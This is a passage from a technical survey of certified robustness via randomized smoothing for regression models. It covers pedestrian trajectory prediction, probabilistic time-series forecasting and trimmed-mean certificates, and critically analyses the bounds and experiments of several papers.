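A self-driving car has to anticipate where nearby pedestrians will walk. Bahari and colleagues certified models for this task and compared the median with an average of clipped outputs. Their models receive nine past positions of a pedestrian, 0.4 seconds apart, and predict the next twelve, which cover 4.8 seconds. Each position has two coordinates in metres, so the input has 18 numbers and the output has 24.

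A predicted position has no natural range, unlike a pixel coordinate or a share of matching bits. Nothing in the network prevents it from predicting that a pedestrian will be 100 metres away after 4.8 seconds, although no one walks that fast.

The perturbation budget was ε = 0.1 metres for the whole observed path. An attacker could shift one position by 10 centimetres or all nine by 3.3 centimetres each. Bahari and colleagues also want the certificate to cover the ordinary errors of a car's tracking system, but a tracker that is off by 10 centimetres at every position has an error with an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 metres, three times the budget.

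### The median against a clipped average

To certify the average, Bahari and colleagues ran each model on its training data, recorded the lowest and highest values it predicted for each of the 24 coordinates, and clipped every noisy output to that range. The median needed no clipping. Both methods used 100 noisy runs per path and noise levels from σ = 0.08 to 0.4 metres, so ε/σ ranged from 1.25 down to 0.25.

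The median's certified intervals were considerably narrower than the average's, and a rough calculation shows why. A person walking at 1.3 metres per second covers about 6 metres in 4.8 seconds. If the model measures positions from the person's current position, the clipping range for a final coordinate must be at least 12 metres wide. At σ = 0.2, the range-based bound for an average in the middle of that range is ±2.3 metres. If the outputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the median's interval is ±0.25 metres.

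The width of the average's certificate comes mainly from the clipping range, though Bahari and colleagues suggest that the average did worse because of outliers among the noisy predictions. A bound that uses the whole distribution of outputs, such as Kumar and colleagues', might have closed much of the gap. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the range-based bound but only weak evidence against averaging.

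Both methods put a denoiser in front of the predictor because the noise is large compared with a pedestrian's movement between observations. A pedestrian moves about half a metre between two observations, and noise with σ = 0.2 typically changes that displacement by 0.28 metres in each direction. The March 2024 preprint used a Wiener filter, a standard statistical filter for time series. The version published in 2025 uses a small diffusion model, which leaves slightly less noise (0.24 metres instead of 0.26 when the input noise is 0.40).

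The two versions use different denoisers, but their main results for the model EqMotion, given below, are identical, so it is unclear which denoiser produced them.

### What 100 runs can support

The published intervals do not account for sampling error. The preprint's code takes the shifted percentiles directly from the 100 outputs, and the published algorithm gives no confidence level. Each path has 48 bounds, two for each coordinate, and each bound has a roughly even chance of falling on the wrong side of the true percentile.

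The binomial rule would fix this but widen the intervals. At σ = 0.2, the shifted percentiles are 30.9% and 69.1%. For 95% confidence in all 48 bounds together, the certificate has to use the 17th and 84th of the 100 sorted values, which makes the interval nearly twice as wide for normally distributed outputs. More runs would shrink the correction and may be practical, since 100 parallel runs of EqMotion took 0.1 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 0.07 seconds for a single run.

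### Final errors and collisions

The final error is the distance between the predicted and the true position after 4.8 seconds, averaged over the test paths. The bounds on the two final coordinates form a rectangle, and the certified final error is the distance from the true position to the farthest point of that rectangle. The table gives the results for median smoothing.

| Model | Final error, original | Final error, smoothed | Certified final error | Collision rate, smoothed | Certified collision rate |
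|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 m | 1.26 m | 2.27 m | 8.0% | 46% |
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduces accuracy only a little here, whereas in object detection it removed a third of the average precision. But the certified errors are too low, because they leave out the correction for sampling. With that correction, EqMotion's certified error of 2.07 metres would probably be closer to 3.

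Bahari and colleagues note that EqMotion is the most accurate model but D-Pool has the lowest certified error, and conclude that accuracy and robustness need not go together. The table only weakly supports this, because D-Pool lost more accuracy in reaching its low certified error. In another of their experiments, with more noise, EqMotion had a final error of 1.20 metres and a rectangle with a half-diagonal of 0.78 metres. These add up to a certified error of at most about 1.98 metres, so EqMotion did at least as well as D-Pool on both measures.

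The ordinary collision rate counts collisions between the predicted path and the paths that neighbours actually took, while the certified rate counts the examples in which at least one neighbour is inside the certified bounds. EqMotion's final rectangle is about as large as a 1.4-metre square, and in a crowd a space that size often contains somebody. The certified rate of 57% is the share of cases in which the certificate can't rule out a collision, and an attack would probably cause far fewer collisions than that. It isn't a strict upper limit, though, because a neighbour just outside the rectangle is still close enough to bump into.

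On a subset of the data, Bahari and colleagues attacked the original EqMotion with the full budget of 0.1 metres, raising its final error from 1.12 to 1.73 metres. The smoothed model's certified error on that subset was higher, at 1.87 metres, although a stronger attack might have raised the original model's error further. They also attacked the smoothed model in a few illustrated scenes, and its predictions stayed within the certified bounds.

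The certificate usually covers changes to only one person's path. Adding noise to the paths of everyone in the scene extends the certificate to attacks that also alter the neighbours' paths, but the half-diagonal of EqMotion's final rectangle then grows from 0.99 to 1.21 metres at the same accuracy.

### The best of 20 paths

Many predictors return several possible paths, called modes, because a pedestrian at a kerb may cross or wait. The usual score, "best of k", compares the true path with only the closest of the k predictions. For EqMotion with k = 20, smoothing gave a final error of 0.39 metres, compared with 1.13 metres for the single-path version. This comparison favours the 20-path version, because the best of its 20 guesses is chosen after the true path is known.

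The preprint built this choice into the certificate. It kept the path closest to the true one in each noisy run, then took the median of those paths. The theorem still applies because the attacker cannot change the true path. But on the road, the pedestrian's future path is unknown, so a car can compute neither this smoothed prediction nor its bounds.

The published version fixes most of this. It computes bounds for each of the 20 modes separately, which requires no knowledge of the future, and uses the true path only to choose which mode to score. The half-diagonal for the chosen mode rose from 0.51 metres in the preprint to 0.64 metres, and the certified final error is 1.38 metres. But a car would get 20 rectangles for every time step and would have to plan around all of them. Certifying all 20 paths together would also require correcting for 960 bounds instead of 48.

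The method assumes that each mode means the same thing in every noisy run. If the third path means "cross" in some runs and "wait" in others, its median has the same problem as that of a detector slot that holds different objects in different runs.

### A path between two options

When a pedestrian could plausibly take several paths, noise can switch the model's prediction from one to another, which causes problems even if the model returns only one path per run. Suppose a pedestrian walking towards a lamp post will pass it on the left or the right. The predicted path ends about 2 metres to the left in 55% of noisy runs and about 2 metres to the right in the other 45%, with a spread of 0.5 metres within each group.

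The average is 0.2 metres left of centre, almost straight into the post. The median is better, at 1.3 metres to the left, but is still closer to the post than 91% of the left-hand predictions. At ε/σ = 0.5, the median's certified interval runs from 1.9 metres left to 1.8 metres right. This spans the whole gap, as it did for the box edge with two clusters, so it is little help to the car's planner.

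When a pedestrian has three possible paths, the median can pick the least likely one, as it can with a detector's numbered class labels. Median smoothing also takes a separate median for each coordinate and time step, so the smoothed path may switch between the possible paths.

### Averaging as a practical defence

Three papers from 2026 deal with this problem differently. The first, *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026), applies smoothing to the paths of vehicles. It averages the predictions from 20 noisy runs anyway and measures whether this helps. It describes this as the first use of smoothing for trajectory prediction, overlooking the work by Bahari and colleagues, and computes no certificates.

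They tested two predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on left turns in a driving simulator (L-GAP) and on German roundabouts (rounD). The attacks changed a vehicle's acceleration and steering, so a real vehicle could still drive the altered path. They added noise either directly to the positions or to the acceleration and steering. The table shows the setting that worked most consistently for each predictor without retraining, with σ = 0.25 metres. The first number in each pair is the average error along the path without an attack, and the second is the error when the attack may shift the path by up to 1 metre.

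| Predictor and data | Noise added to | Original | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | positions | 0.47 / 2.06 m | 0.47 / 2.02 m |
| Trajectron++, rounD | positions | 0.12 / 6.34 m | 0.34 / 2.71 m |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | controls | 1.17 / 2.95 m | 1.16 / 1.43 m |
| ADAPT, rounD | controls | 0.54 / 0.75 m | 0.49 / 0.57 m |

The benefit of smoothing varies widely. It halves ADAPT's error under attack on L-GAP but hardly helps Trajectron++ there. On the roundabouts, it more than halves Trajectron++'s error under attack but almost triples its error when there is no attack. Training Trajectron++ with noise in the controls reduced its error under attack further, to 1.10 metres.

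Poorly chosen noise can increase the error. Adding control noise of σ = 1 metre to Trajectron++ without retraining it raised its error under a 0.25-metre attack from 5.0 to 10.6 metres. Schumann and colleagues don't say whether their attacks took the smoothing into account. If the attacks didn't, an attacker who knows about the noise may cause larger errors than those in the table.

### Certifying that a prediction is close enough

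In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) base the certificate on a pass-or-fail test of each noisy run instead of combining the paths. A run passes if the predicted path's average distance from the true path, taken over the time steps, is at most s. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), as for a majority vote between two classes. Here p is a lower confidence bound on the share of runs that pass, so the certificate accounts for sampling error.

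The method has two versions. In one, a run passes if the best of its 20 paths is close enough. In the other, "all possible predictions" must be close enough, which in practice means at least 99% of the paths the model draws in that run.

The best-of-20 version used 10,000 noisy runs at 99.9% confidence and s = 2 metres. This is a loose requirement, since the four original models have best-of-20 errors of only 0.21 to 0.29 metres. Noise of σ = 1 metre raised MemoNet's error from 0.21 to 0.59 metres but lowered Trajectron++'s from 0.29 to 0.26. Noise that strong hides most of a pedestrian's observed motion, so the improvement probably comes from how the predictions are scored. TrajRS groups all the noisy predictions into 20 clusters and scores the cluster centre closest to the truth. When noise scatters the predictions widely, one of the 20 centres is quite likely to land near the true path.

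The version for all predictions is harder to satisfy. The table gives certified radii for one pedestrian, with σ = 0.3 metres and 1,000 noisy runs of 1,000 predictions each.

| Model | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| MID | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 m | 0.48 m | 0.70 m |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 m | 0.38 m | 0.56 m |

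A radius of 0.73 metres is about the most that 1,000 runs can certify at this noise level. AgentFormer and MemoNet get no certificate at 2 metres. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to the variety of futures that the models predict, so this version penalises that variety.

These radii are several times the 0.1 metres of Bahari and colleagues, but the guarantees are weaker than they seem, for three reasons. Both versions need the true path, so they work only on recorded data. They guarantee that most noisy runs stay close to the true path, but TrajRS reports a cluster centre, which the theorem doesn't cover. Finally, the definition of robustness lets the attacker change each person's past path by the full radius, while the theorem limits the combined Euclidean length of all the changes. In a scene with four neighbours, a certified radius of 0.73 metres therefore allows a simultaneous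 change of only 0.33 metres per person.

The published version of the earlier work computes bounds for every mode, so Zhang and colleagues' criticism that its certificates cover only the best mode applies only to the preprint.

### Smoothing each option separately

Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, keep the options separate by sorting the noisy predictions into clusters. Within each cluster, their method discards a chosen share of the lowest and highest values in every coordinate and averages the rest. If it discards almost all the values, each average becomes a median. The smoothed predictor returns one of these averages at random, with a probability equal to its cluster's share of the predictions. In the lamp post example, it would return a path on the left 55% of the time and a path on the right 45% of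 the time, but never one through the middle.

Each cluster gets a box that contains most of its predictions, and the theorem guarantees a minimum probability that the returned path lies in one of the boxes under any attack within the budget. An attack can move predictions out of the boxes and change each cluster's share of the predictions, so the proof applies the limits on q to both effects and takes the worst combination.

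In this worst case, the guaranteed probability falls quickly as the budget grows. Suppose two clusters contain 60% and 40% of the runs, each cluster's box holds 85% of its runs, and trimming discards 40% of the values at each end. With many runs, the guaranteed probability is close to 100% at a budget of 0.15σ but close to zero at 0.5σ. Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that extra clusters can make the bound more conservative.

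One test used 200 left-turn situations from L-GAP. A car drove on if the predicted probability that the oncoming driver would wait was above 95%, and a decision counted as risky if both vehicles went. The risk rate was 2.5% with clustered smoothing, 7.5% with a plain average and 16.5% with a trimmed average without clusters. The other two methods often gave overconfident predictions of the driver's behavior because averaging had removed one of the options. A low risk rate is not enough by itself, since a car that never goes has a rate of zero.

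Clustered smoothing also stayed closer to the base predictor's own distribution of noisy outputs. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another, was 3.80, compared with 4.70 for the plain average and 5.18 for the trimmed average. The reference distribution comes from the base predictor under noise, although the abstract calls it the "groundtruth distribution", so the result shows that the method preserves the different paths the model predicts but doesn't show whether those paths are correct.

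In a second test, a simulated drone had to fly through one of two gaps between obstacles. In one set of 100 flights, it crashed 36 times without smoothing, 41 times with the trimmed average and 10 times with clustered smoothing. The certificate applies to each steering command separately, not to the whole flight.

The guarantee holds only if the predictions are divided into the same clusters at the clean and the attacked input. This condition is easy to break in practice because the algorithm derives the clusters from noisy copies of whatever input it receives. If a car clusters the predictions anew for each observation, an attacker can change the clusters along with the predictions, just as they could change the reference boxes in object detection. Figueiredo and colleagues leave clusters that depend on the input to future work.

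## Probabilistic time-series forecasts

A probabilistic forecaster returns a distribution over future values instead of a single number. A power company, for example, may want to know the level that tomorrow's demand has a 10% chance of exceeding, so it can hold enough capacity in reserve. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) extended randomized smoothing to such models. The input is the series' past readings, and the attacker changes some of them, for instance by tampering with a meter.

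### The smoothed forecast as a mixture

Yoon and colleagues keep the whole distribution of noisy outputs, whereas median smoothing reduces it to one number. They draw a value from the smoothed forecast by adding Gaussian noise of level σ to every past reading, running the base model on the noisy history, and sampling once from the distribution it returns. The smoothed forecast is therefore a mixture of the forecasts from all the noisy histories.

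Let B(z, y) be the probability that the base model, given the history z, assigns to values of y or less. The distribution function of the smoothed forecast is its average under noise:

F_x(y) = E[B(x + G, y)].

B always lies between 0 and 1, so the limits on q apply to F_x(y) at every threshold y. The rest of the percentile proof carries over unchanged and gives, for every level p at once,

Q_x(p₋) ≤ Q_{x+δ}(p) ≤ Q_x(p₊).

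As before, this requires no limit on the range or the tails of the forecast.

Suppose the base model's demand forecast is normal with a mean of 1,000 MW and a standard deviation of 30 MW, and the noise moves its mean with a standard deviation of 40 MW. The mixture is then normal with a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²) = 50 MW, and its 90th percentile is 1,064 MW. If the attack budget is half the noise level, the shifted percentiles for p = 90% are 78.3% and 96.3%, so no attack within the budget can move the 90th percentile below 1,039 MW or above 1,089 MW. Estimating these bounds from 2,000 samples, with 99.999% confidence for each, widens the interval to about 1,033 to 1,103 MW. Each sample must come from its own noisy history, because the binomial rule assumes independent draws and draws that share a noisy history are not independent.

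The certificate treats the forecaster's own uncertainty as something the attacker might control. If a base model ignores its history and always returns the same normal forecast with a spread of 30 MW, no attack can change that forecast. The bound still allows every percentile to move by 15 MW at the same budget, because it uses only the mixture, which could also come from a model that returns a single number for each noisy history.

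One can avoid this problem with ordinary median smoothing by treating the forecast's 90th percentile as the model's output and taking its median over the noisy runs. In the first example the interval shrinks from ±25 to ±20 MW, and for the model that ignores its history it shrinks to zero. The median also keeps the forecast at its original width, while the mixture widens it. With the mixture, an interval meant to contain demand 80% of the time would contain it about 97% of the time if the original forecast was right. Median smoothing can take more computation, though, because many forecasters can only produce samples for later time steps, and each noisy run would then need many samples to estimate its own 90th percentile.

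### The average gap between quantiles

To express the change in a whole forecast as one number, Yoon and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average gap between the quantiles of two distributions:

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |Q_x(p) − Q_{x+δ}(p)| dp.

If an attack raises a forecast by 10 MW without changing its shape, every quantile rises by 10 MW, so W₁ is 10 MW. If it instead widens a normal forecast from a standard deviation of 30 MW to 50 MW without moving the median, the outer quantiles move a lot and W₁ is about 16 MW.

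This distance also limits the damage to decisions that depend on expected costs. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem, W₁ is the largest change in the average of any quantity that changes by at most one unit per unit of the forecast variable. If a company's costs change by at most €100 for each megawatt of demand, a W₁ of 5 MW limits the change in expected cost to €500. Yoon and colleagues chose the distance partly for this reason, since an attacker may target any of several statistics, such as the price of a stock option.

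A forecaster is called robust at a given history if W₁ stays below a chosen limit at each future time step for every input change below a chosen size. This definition treats the steps separately, so it does not bound the percentiles of a day's total or peak. To bound those, one can compute the total or peak of each sampled future and apply the percentile bound to it directly.

Their Theorem 1 bounds how fast W₁ can grow as an attack begins:

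limsup W₁ / ‖δ‖₂ ≤ (1/σ) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(F_x(y))) dy as ‖δ‖₂ → 0,

where φ is again the height of the standard bell curve and the integral runs over all values of y. The proof uses the Lipschitz fact behind the percentile bound. At each threshold y, the probability F_x(y) can change by at most φ(Φ⁻¹(F_x(y)))/σ per unit of input change. W₁ also equals the area between the two distribution functions, so adding up these rates over all thresholds gives the theorem.

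For a normal smoothed forecast with mean μ and standard deviation s, Φ⁻¹(F_x(y)) is (y − μ)/s. The integral is then s, the area under a standard bell curve stretched horizontally by a factor of s, and the theorem limits the forecast's rate of change to s/σ. With s = 50 MW and σ = 20 MW, the forecast moves by at most 2.5 MW for each megawatt of input change. The percentile bound gives the same figure for normal outputs.

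### Tails and larger attacks

Theorem 1 gives a rate at the clean history, but multiplying that rate by the budget does not always give a valid bound. Suppose a supplier's smoothed forecast for a spare part gives a 99% chance of no orders next week and a 1% chance of an order for 1,000 units. The theorem's rate is 26.7/σ, which suggests that an attack of length σ could change the forecast by about 27 units. But such an attack could raise the chance of the large order from 1% to 9.2%, a W₁ distance of 82 units, because the rate increases as the large order becomes more likely.

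The percentile bound gives a limit for any finite budget. Each quantile can move at most as far as the more distant of its two bounds, so

W₁ ≤ ∫₀¹ max{Q_x(p₊) − Q_x(p), Q_x(p) − Q_x(p₋)} dp.

This limit, like a bound on an average, is finite only if the tails are thin enough and is hard to estimate from samples, but a single quantile has neither problem.

Yoon and colleagues also prove that, for attacks of any size, W₁ is at most a constant C times the size of the attack. They assume that a single function with finite area under it limits the probability of extreme forecasts for every possible history. This holds if the forecast's mean and variance stay within fixed limits for all histories. Normal distributions, negative binomial distributions, and Student's t distributions with more than two degrees of freedom all qualify if their parameters are bounded. A forecaster that scales its output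 with the size of past readings does not qualify unless the output is clipped.

The proof establishes a finite bound, but its constant C is too large to be useful. For a history of 96 hourly readings, a mean of at most 1,000 MW and a spread of at most 100 MW, C is about 20,000/σ, compared with the local rate of 50/σ in the example above. A factor of 12 in this gap arises because the proof uses the length of the whole noise vector, although only the component along the attack matters.

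Smoothing adds noise only to the past values of the series. Many forecasters also use other inputs, such as prices or planned promotions, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who changes those.

### A corrupted new reading

Time series raise another problem because new readings keep arriving and one of them may be wrong. Suppose a model has forecast the next 14 days, and the first day's reading then arrives at twice its true value. Yoon and colleagues want the updated forecast for the other 13 days to stay close to the old one.

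Their method applies to autoregressive forecasters, which predict one step at a time and feed each prediction back in as if it were an observation. It adds noise only to the values that come after the original history, which are the new reading and the model's own predictions. At each step it runs the model many times with fresh noise, takes the average as the forecast, and feeds that average into the next step.

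The resulting guarantee limits the change in the forecast to a multiple of the gap between the new reading and the model's earlier prediction of it. Errors can build up, however, because each altered prediction becomes an input for the next. If the forecast at each step can change by at most 0.5 per unit of change in its inputs, the printed proof's limit on the change in the last of the 13 forecasts is 65 times the original gap. The proof adds the lengths of the successive changes. Because these changes affect different coordinates, they can instead be combined using the Pythagorean theorem, which reduces the factor to 1.9.

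The printed algorithm also has an indexing mistake. With one new reading, it would feed in the model's old prediction and never use the reading. The published forecasts respond to the reading, so the code must differ from the printed algorithm.

Consistency is a questionable goal when the new reading may be correct. If a sudden jump in demand is real, a good forecaster should change its forecast, but the guarantee limits that change just as it limits the response to a false reading.

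### The DeepAR experiments

Yoon and colleagues tested both methods on DeepAR, a widely used recurrent network. DeepAR predicts a distribution for the next step, draws a value from it, adds that value to the history and repeats. Each pass produces one possible future, called a sample path. The four datasets were exchange rates, road traffic, electricity use and M4-Daily, a collection of daily series from a forecasting competition.

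The attacks were designed to distort the forecast for a single future step. Their size is measured relative to the readings, as √((δ₁/x₁)² + (δ₂/x₂)² + …), so a budget of 1.0 allows a 100% change in one reading or about a 10% change in each of 96. The noise was also relative, with a standard deviation of σ times each reading. The experiments compared smoothing with noise training, which adds relative noise of 0.1 to the training data. They included attacks generated against both the smoothed and the original models, using 100 sample paths.

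The table gives results for the last forecast step, averaged over ten runs. Each figure is the total absolute error as a share of the total true value. The first number in each pair is without an attack, and the second is with an attack at a relative budget of 1.0.

| Dataset (smoothing noise) | Original | Smoothed | Noise training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates (σ = 0.5) | 3.6% / 21.0% | 4.3% / 19.2% | 2.2% / 11.7% | 2.3% / 9.9% |
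| M4-Daily (σ = 0.5) | 6.2% / 37.6% | 6.5% / 32.7% | 5.6% / 21.9% | 5.5% / 19.4% |
| Traffic (σ = 0.5) | 18.3% / 43.5% | 22.9% / 38.9% | 17.9% / 37.8% | 21.3% / 34.8% |
| Electricity (σ = 0.1) | 9.3% / 40.3% | 9.3% / 40.1% | 8.6% / 30.6% | 8.6% / 30.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from noise training. It cuts the error under attack by 13% to 44%, while smoothing the original model cuts it by at most 13%. On the traffic data, smoothing also raises the error by a quarter when there is no attack. Smoothing has almost no effect on the electricity data, where the attack is ten times the noise level.

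The appendix to Yoon and colleagues' paper has exceptions to their claim that noise training is strongly better at all attack levels. On M4-Daily at a budget of 1.4, the noise-trained model has an error of 49.3% at the last step, compared with 44.2% for the original. Smoothing the noise-trained model reduces its error to 41.5%.

The results for corrupted new readings are similar. When the new M4-Daily reading was twice its true value, the original model's forecasts changed by 26.9% of their total. Smoothing the future steps reduced this to 18.5%, noise training to 9.7%, and the two together to 9.9%. When the new reading was correct, smoothing made the forecasts less consistent, increasing the change from 0.7% to 3.7%.

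These experiments measure errors and changes in point forecasts. They do not test how far the quantiles move, and they report neither a value for the theorem's rate nor a certified interval for any forecast. Yoon and colleagues stress that only the smoothed models come with a guarantee, but the results do not show how strong that guarantee is.

A certificate based on 100 sample paths could not have been very strong. At 95% confidence for each bound, 100 samples can certify a median only for budgets up to 1.89σ. This is a relative budget of 0.94 at σ = 0.5 and 0.19 at σ = 0.1, while the attacks used relative budgets up to 1.4.

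The relative noise causes a more basic problem, because it depends on readings that the attacker can change. Yoon and colleagues write that their results still apply to a version of the model rescaled for each input, but this overlooks that dependence. With a relative budget of 1.0, an attacker can set one reading to zero, which removes the noise on it. Every noisy copy of the attacked history then has an exact zero there, while noisy copies of the clean history almost never do. A base model that reacts to exact zeros could therefore change its forecast completely.

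Logarithms would solve this for series with only positive values. One would add Gaussian noise to the logarithm of each reading, convert back, and measure attacks by the change in the logarithms. Doubling any reading would then be a change of 0.69, and setting one to zero would exceed any budget. Yoon and colleagues note that their theorems extend to reversible transformations of the input like this one, although their example is the frequency domain.

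### Attacks through other series

Some models forecast several related series together, which lets an attacker distort the forecast for one by altering the others. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, demonstrated this on DeepVAR, which forecast ten series at once in their tests. They measured the effect using quantile loss, which penalises errors in the forecast's 10th to 90th percentiles. On electricity data, altering one other customer's past readings raised the loss for the target customer by 20%, and altering five customers' readings raised it by 102%.

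Smoothing can cover such attacks if it adds noise to every series, since the perturbation δ then includes the changes to all of them. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability that all d series stay below any given set of levels changes by at most (√d/σ)‖δ‖₂. They present this as an advance on Theorem 1 because it holds for attacks of any size, although the result with the constant C already held for attacks of any size in the case of single series.

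Their bound is much looser than it needs to be. The limits on q show that no probability can change by more than 2Φ(‖δ‖₂/(2σ)) − 1, however many series there are. For ten series and an attack of length 0.1σ, the theorem allows a change of 32 percentage points, while this formula allows 4. For an attack of length σ, the theorem allows a change of 316 points, which is no restriction, while the formula allows 38. The printed proof also omits the number of time steps when computing the length of the noise, but the theorem is still true because the sharper limit implies it.

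The theorem's smoothed model is the mixture, but the printed algorithm averages the sampled forecasts into a single value. An average of 100 samples varies only a tenth as much as one sample, so it gives almost no information about the forecast's percentiles. However, the experiments score percentiles from 100 sample paths, so they may have used the mixture.

The table shows the quantile loss on the electricity data when the attacker alters up to nine other series. "Adversarial training", another method from the same paper, trains the forecaster against a network that learns to generate attacks.

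| Series altered | No defence | Noise training | Noise training and smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.295 | 0.283 | 0.299 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.556 | 0.527 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |

Smoothing adds almost nothing to noise training here. Liu and colleagues conclude that smoothing is more robust than noise training alone, but the differences are small and some favor noise training. Adversarial training does better than smoothing when the attacker controls many series, especially on traffic data, where its loss was 0.197 with nine series altered, compared with 0.424 for smoothing.

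The noise was far too weak to certify forecasts against these attacks. The attacker could change each reading by half of the largest value in the history, while the noise had a standard deviation of at most a tenth of that value. Changing all 96 past readings of just one series by the full amount gives an attack whose Euclidean length is at least 49 times the noise's standard deviation, and no smoothing certificate can cover an attack that large. Like Yoon and colleagues, Liu and colleagues report no numerical certificate.

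### Large pretrained forecasters

Newer forecasters train on large collections of series from many fields and then predict new series without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of them. Attacks that used the model's gradients increased TimesFM's error by 15 to 49 times its normal value, depending on the dataset, and increased the error of the three other models attacked this way by 4% to 163%. Readings close to the start of the forecast were the most vulnerable. A longer history improved a model's normal accuracy but also gave the attacker more readings to change. Extending the history from 128 to 512 readings increased the error under one attack more than sevenfold.

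One could smooth any of these models, but the size of the attacks is again an obstacle. In a series with a variance of 1, the weakest attack in the study could change 32 of the 128 readings by 0.25 each, an ℓ2 length of 1.4. Even a loose certificate, with an attack budget of twice the noise level, would need noise of 0.7 standard deviations on every reading. The strongest attack would require 5.7 standard deviations, enough to obscure the series. Zhang and colleagues list certified robustness as future work, and no later study appears to report a certified interval for a large pretrained forecaster.

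Recent defences for energy forecasting try to detect attacks instead. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) proposes a detector for large forecasting models, and notes that many earlier detectors learn from known attacks and can miss new ones. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, combine a detector with a filter that repairs suspicious readings. They argue that smoothing's guarantees may not capture attacks that unfold over time. This is a fair objection to an ℓ2 budget, because delaying a series by an hour can change every reading substantially. Their system also has to run within 16 milliseconds and takes 8 on average, which leaves little time for the thousands of model runs that smoothing needs. However, the system gives no guarantee, and they assume that the attacker doesn't know the detector's exact settings.

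Using a different distance measure could address the objection about timing. *Fortifying Time Series* certifies anomaly detectors using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the time axis to line up two series before comparing them. The paper does not cover forecasts.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, derive an exact worst case without sampling, but only for a simplified forecaster. If the network's nonlinear parts have no effect, the forecast is a matrix H times the history, and an attack with Euclidean norm 1 can change the whole forecast by at most the largest singular value of H. The percentile bound from smoothing is also exact for a single future step of such a linear model. For several steps together, the matrix formula gives a tighter bound than combining separate smoothing bounds for each step, because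 the attack that is worst for one step is usually not the worst for the next.

Their formula also shows that if the model's internal state tends to grow from step to step, the possible damage grows exponentially with the number of steps in the history or forecast. For the full nonlinear model, Anand and Pappas only measured the error under attack. They allowed attacks of any length that a detector would not notice. On hourly electricity data, these attacks had a length of about 634 kW and raised the average error of a model trained to resist them from 46 to 225 kW. Covering attacks of that length by smoothing, again with the budget at twice the noise level, would require noise of 317 kW on every reading, nearly seven times the model's normal error.

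## Certificates from trimmed means, variances and gradients

Other methods besides percentile smoothing can certify a black-box regression model. Some fix a range of acceptable outputs and count how many noisy runs land in it. Others bound how far the average output can move, using the variance of the outputs and the slope of the smoothed model.

### A region of acceptable outputs

Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, let the user decide which outputs are acceptable, such as any camera position within 5 metres of a reference value. Let q be the probability that a noisy run lands in this region. By the limits on q, an attack of length ε can lower that probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ) at worst. It therefore stays at or above a chosen level P for every attack up to

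ε = σ(Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

If 95% of noisy runs land in the region and the user wants at least 80% under attack, the certified radius is 0.80σ.

This guarantee applies to a single noisy run, which may still miss the region 20% of the time. At P = 50% it also covers the median, because an interval that holds more than half of the outputs must contain their median. The percentile bound gives a tighter interval for the median because it treats the two sides separately. At ε/σ = 1.44, RS-Reg requires 92.5% of the clean outputs to be inside the interval, while the percentile bound allows up to 7.5% to fall outside on each side, so 85% inside can be enough. For the box edge with normally distributed outputs and a spread of 5 pixels, RS-Reg certifies ±8.9 pixels and the percentile bound ±7.2.

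RS-Reg smooths a model by averaging its outputs, and certifying that average requires known output limits. Suppose the base model puts the camera at 35 metres, its outputs can range from −15 to 85, and the tolerance is 5 metres. If the acceptable outputs average exactly 35 and all the others equal 85, the overall average stays within tolerance only if at most 10% of outputs are unacceptable. The theorem requires that the acceptable outputs average close to the base prediction even under attack, which nobody can check from the clean input.

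A second version drops this assumption but widens the acceptable range for the average. Rekavandi and colleagues tested it on DSAC*, which estimates a camera's position from a photograph, with 120 images of a Cambridge college court. Their settings widened the tolerance from 5 metres to 15. Averaging reduced the position error but helped the certified radius less, mainly because of the wide output range.

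The preprint's formula for this version also rounds the permitted number of unacceptable runs up instead of down, which matters because the experiment averaged only ten runs. In the example at 35 metres, if each run has an 80% chance of being acceptable, the formula gives an 84% chance that the average is acceptable, but the correct worst-case figure is 68%.

### Trimming before averaging

One remedy is to discard extreme outputs before averaging. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, by Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, describes α-smoothing, which sorts the n outputs, drops a share α from each end and averages the rest. With α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median. Clustered smoothing, by Figueiredo and colleagues, trims the outputs within each cluster in the same way.

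If at most αn of the n outputs are unacceptable, trimming αn from each end removes them all, even if they all lie on the same side. The remaining outputs are all in the acceptable interval, so their average is too. The chance of success is therefore at least the binomial probability of αn or fewer unacceptable outputs in n runs. With 50 runs that are each acceptable 90% of the time, trimming 20% from each end gives at least a 99% chance of an acceptable result. Without trimming, the guaranteed chance by the same argument is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.

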